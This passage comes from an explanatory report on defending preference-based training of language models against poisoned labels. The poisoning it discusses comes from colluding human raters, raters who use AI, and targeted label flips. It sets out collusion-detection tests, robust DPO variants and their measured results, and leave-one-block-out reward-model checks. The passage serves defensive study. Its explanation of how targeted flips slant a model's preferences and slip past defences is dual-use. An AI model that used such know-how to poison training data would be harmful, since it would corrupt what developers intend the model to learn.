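Traganitis and Giannakis also propose a test for collusion based on how often each pair of raters agrees. If raters err independently, their individual error rates predict how often they agree, but colluders don't fit that pattern. The test sorts raters into two groups and treats the larger one, or the one containing a rater the developer trusts, as honest.

The detection method worked almost perfectly when 30 percent of raters colluded and answered correctly whenever they weren't lying. But when colluders lied on only a small share of items and made ordinary mistakes on the rest, it put all the raters in one group and detected no colluders. A group that slants its ratings on a single subject would look much like this second case.

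Random assignment makes it harder to test whether two raters agree suspiciously often, because they rarely label the same items. If 2,000 raters each label 500 pairs of responses and each pair gets three labels, two raters share less than one pair on average. The developer could give everyone the same 30 pairs on a suspect subject. Two group members would agree on all 30, while two honest raters who each independently pick the more popular response 70 percent of the time would do so about once in 12 million tries. But this would take 60,000 labels, or 6 percent of all the labels collected, and covering 100 subjects would take six times as many labels as the whole project. People who sincerely share a strong view would also agree on all 30.

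Testing every possible group of raters for collusion is impractical, since even 40 raters can form about a trillion groups. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) deals with the same problem among reviewers of scientific papers. Its method starts with reviewers who share research interests or affiliations, looks for clusters with unusual scores, and then removes members who appear innocent. A developer could start with raters who share a contractor, recruitment date or payment details. But colleagues may honestly agree, so the developer should investigate a suspicious cluster before deleting its labels.

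### Raters who ask an AI

Raters can also make the same errors without coordinating if they hand their work to the same AI system. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they believed an AI had written, and about a third of those 44 had noticed very similar answers from different workers. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in part of the survey itself.

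These figures are for written answers, where an AI-like style is one of the main clues. A rater who only chooses between two answers writes no text to examine, but a developer can still look for raters who work unusually fast.

Velutharambath and colleagues cite a study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they used AI for open-ended questions. If the same share of raters asked a single AI model which answer was better, that model would supply most of the votes on about 27 percent of pairs judged by three people. The figure would be lower if raters used different models, because those models would sometimes disagree.

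Random assignment does not prevent this, because the raters who use AI are spread throughout the pool. Known-answer questions may not catch them either, since a good AI model will answer most of the questions correctly, and a reliability model may then give these raters extra weight. A test for excessive agreement is more likely to catch them. The developer could also run popular AI models on the same pairs and look for raters who match one of them too closely.

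### Training on labels that may be false

Some false labels will get past these checks, so researchers have designed training methods that allow for them. One correction, proposed by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan in 2024, assumes that someone has flipped a known share ε of labels at random. It replaces the usual loss ℓ with

((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′)/(1 − 2ε)

where ℓ′ is the loss if the label were reversed. This undoes the shrinkage that random flips cause. When ε is 30 percent, the loss becomes 1.75ℓ − 0.75ℓ′, so training pushes harder towards every recorded label, including the false ones. That is a problem if the false labels all push in the same direction.

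*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence against deliberately chosen label flips. The paper covers simple models that score an answer as a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, the effect of flipping a label depends on how different the two answers' features are, so the developer can calculate each pair's potential impact before training, without knowing which labels are false. The method removes the K pairs with the largest potential impact and runs DPO on the rest.

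Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any K flips can change the gradient, the direction and strength of the push that training gives the model:

change in gradient ≤ (Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

N is the number of pairs, S is the total potential impact of the removed pairs, and δ is the largest potential impact among those that remain. The first term accounts for good data that is thrown away, and the second for false labels that remain. A further proof limits how far the finished model can move, provided that training stays within a bounded region. Both results require K to be at least the true number of flips, which a developer would not normally know.

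The method was tested on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 30 percent of the labels flipped. The table shows how far each model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, so lower is better. The targeted flips were chosen to push the model towards a particular goal. The "penalty" discourages the model from moving away from its starting point.

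| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the largest impact | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Random-flip correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removing K pairs | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removing K pairs, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, designed for changing preferences | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

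The random-flip correction did best against random flips, but against targeted flips it did almost four times worse than no defence. Removing pairs worked very well when those pairs had the false labels. Under the targeted attack, it removed only 42 percent of the false labels, along with many good ones, and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Adding the penalty helped, but WDPO, a method for data whose preferences shift between groups or over time, did better. However, WDPO moved the model almost as far from the clean result even when there was no attack.

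The figure of zero for removing pairs when there was no attack assumes that the developer knew to set K to zero. If the developer prepared for 48,000 flips and there were none, the difference was 0.018.

A coordinated minority would probably flip far fewer than 30 percent of labels. Yang and colleagues also ran smaller tests on three datasets, with targeted flips of 5 percent. In those tests, every method with the penalty ended two to three times as far from the clean result as ordinary DPO, so the defence did more damage than the attack. But these measurements average over many prompts, so they could miss serious damage on one subject.

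The proof does not cover chatbots, whose features change during training. A preliminary test had promising results, but it used a tiny neural network and a large attack, with 30 percent targeted flips. Removing pairs and adding the penalty reduced the difference from 0.213 to 0.115.

Another approach is to filter preference data with a second AI model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on part of the human labels, let it label the remaining pairs, and gave more weight to the choices it was confident about. With only 20 percent of the human labels, this beat ordinary DPO trained on all of them. They judged the results with a separate reward model and ran each experiment once. They studied ordinary noise, not an attack.

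Whether this would help against a coordinated group depends on who supplies the first labels. If a small, well-checked team does, the rest of the pool has no influence on the labels used for training. But if the group supplies 40 percent of the first labels on a subject, as in the earlier example, the small model learns to give the wrong answer a 58 percent probability of being preferred. It would then favour the wrong answer in every remaining pair on the subject, though with a weight of only 0.16, compared with 0.40 for an honest 70–30 preference.

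### Training without a block of raters

A developer can test for this more directly by training a second reward model without a particular block of raters and comparing the two models on each subject. In the same example, the majority's answer has a 42 percent chance of winning under the slanted reward model. That chance returns to 70 percent if the removed block includes the whole coordinated group.

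How well the test works depends on how the developer forms the blocks. If the developer divides the pool into 20 random blocks and the group is spread evenly among them, removing any one block takes out a twentieth of both the false labels and the honest ones. The group's share stays at 40 percent, so the comparison doesn't reveal it. Blocks based on contractor or recruitment date are more likely to reveal a group whose members joined together.

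A large change in ratings after removing a block of raters does not prove that the block was coordinated. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, mean ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, although there was no known campaign. The developer should also remove random blocks of the same size to see how much change is normal.

Retraining only the reward model takes less computing than retraining the chatbot, but it can miss the combined attacks on example answers and preference labels that Sanderson and colleagues tested. If one contractor supplied both the answers and the labels, the developer would have to remove that contractor's work from both training stages, retrain the chatbot and compare it with the original.
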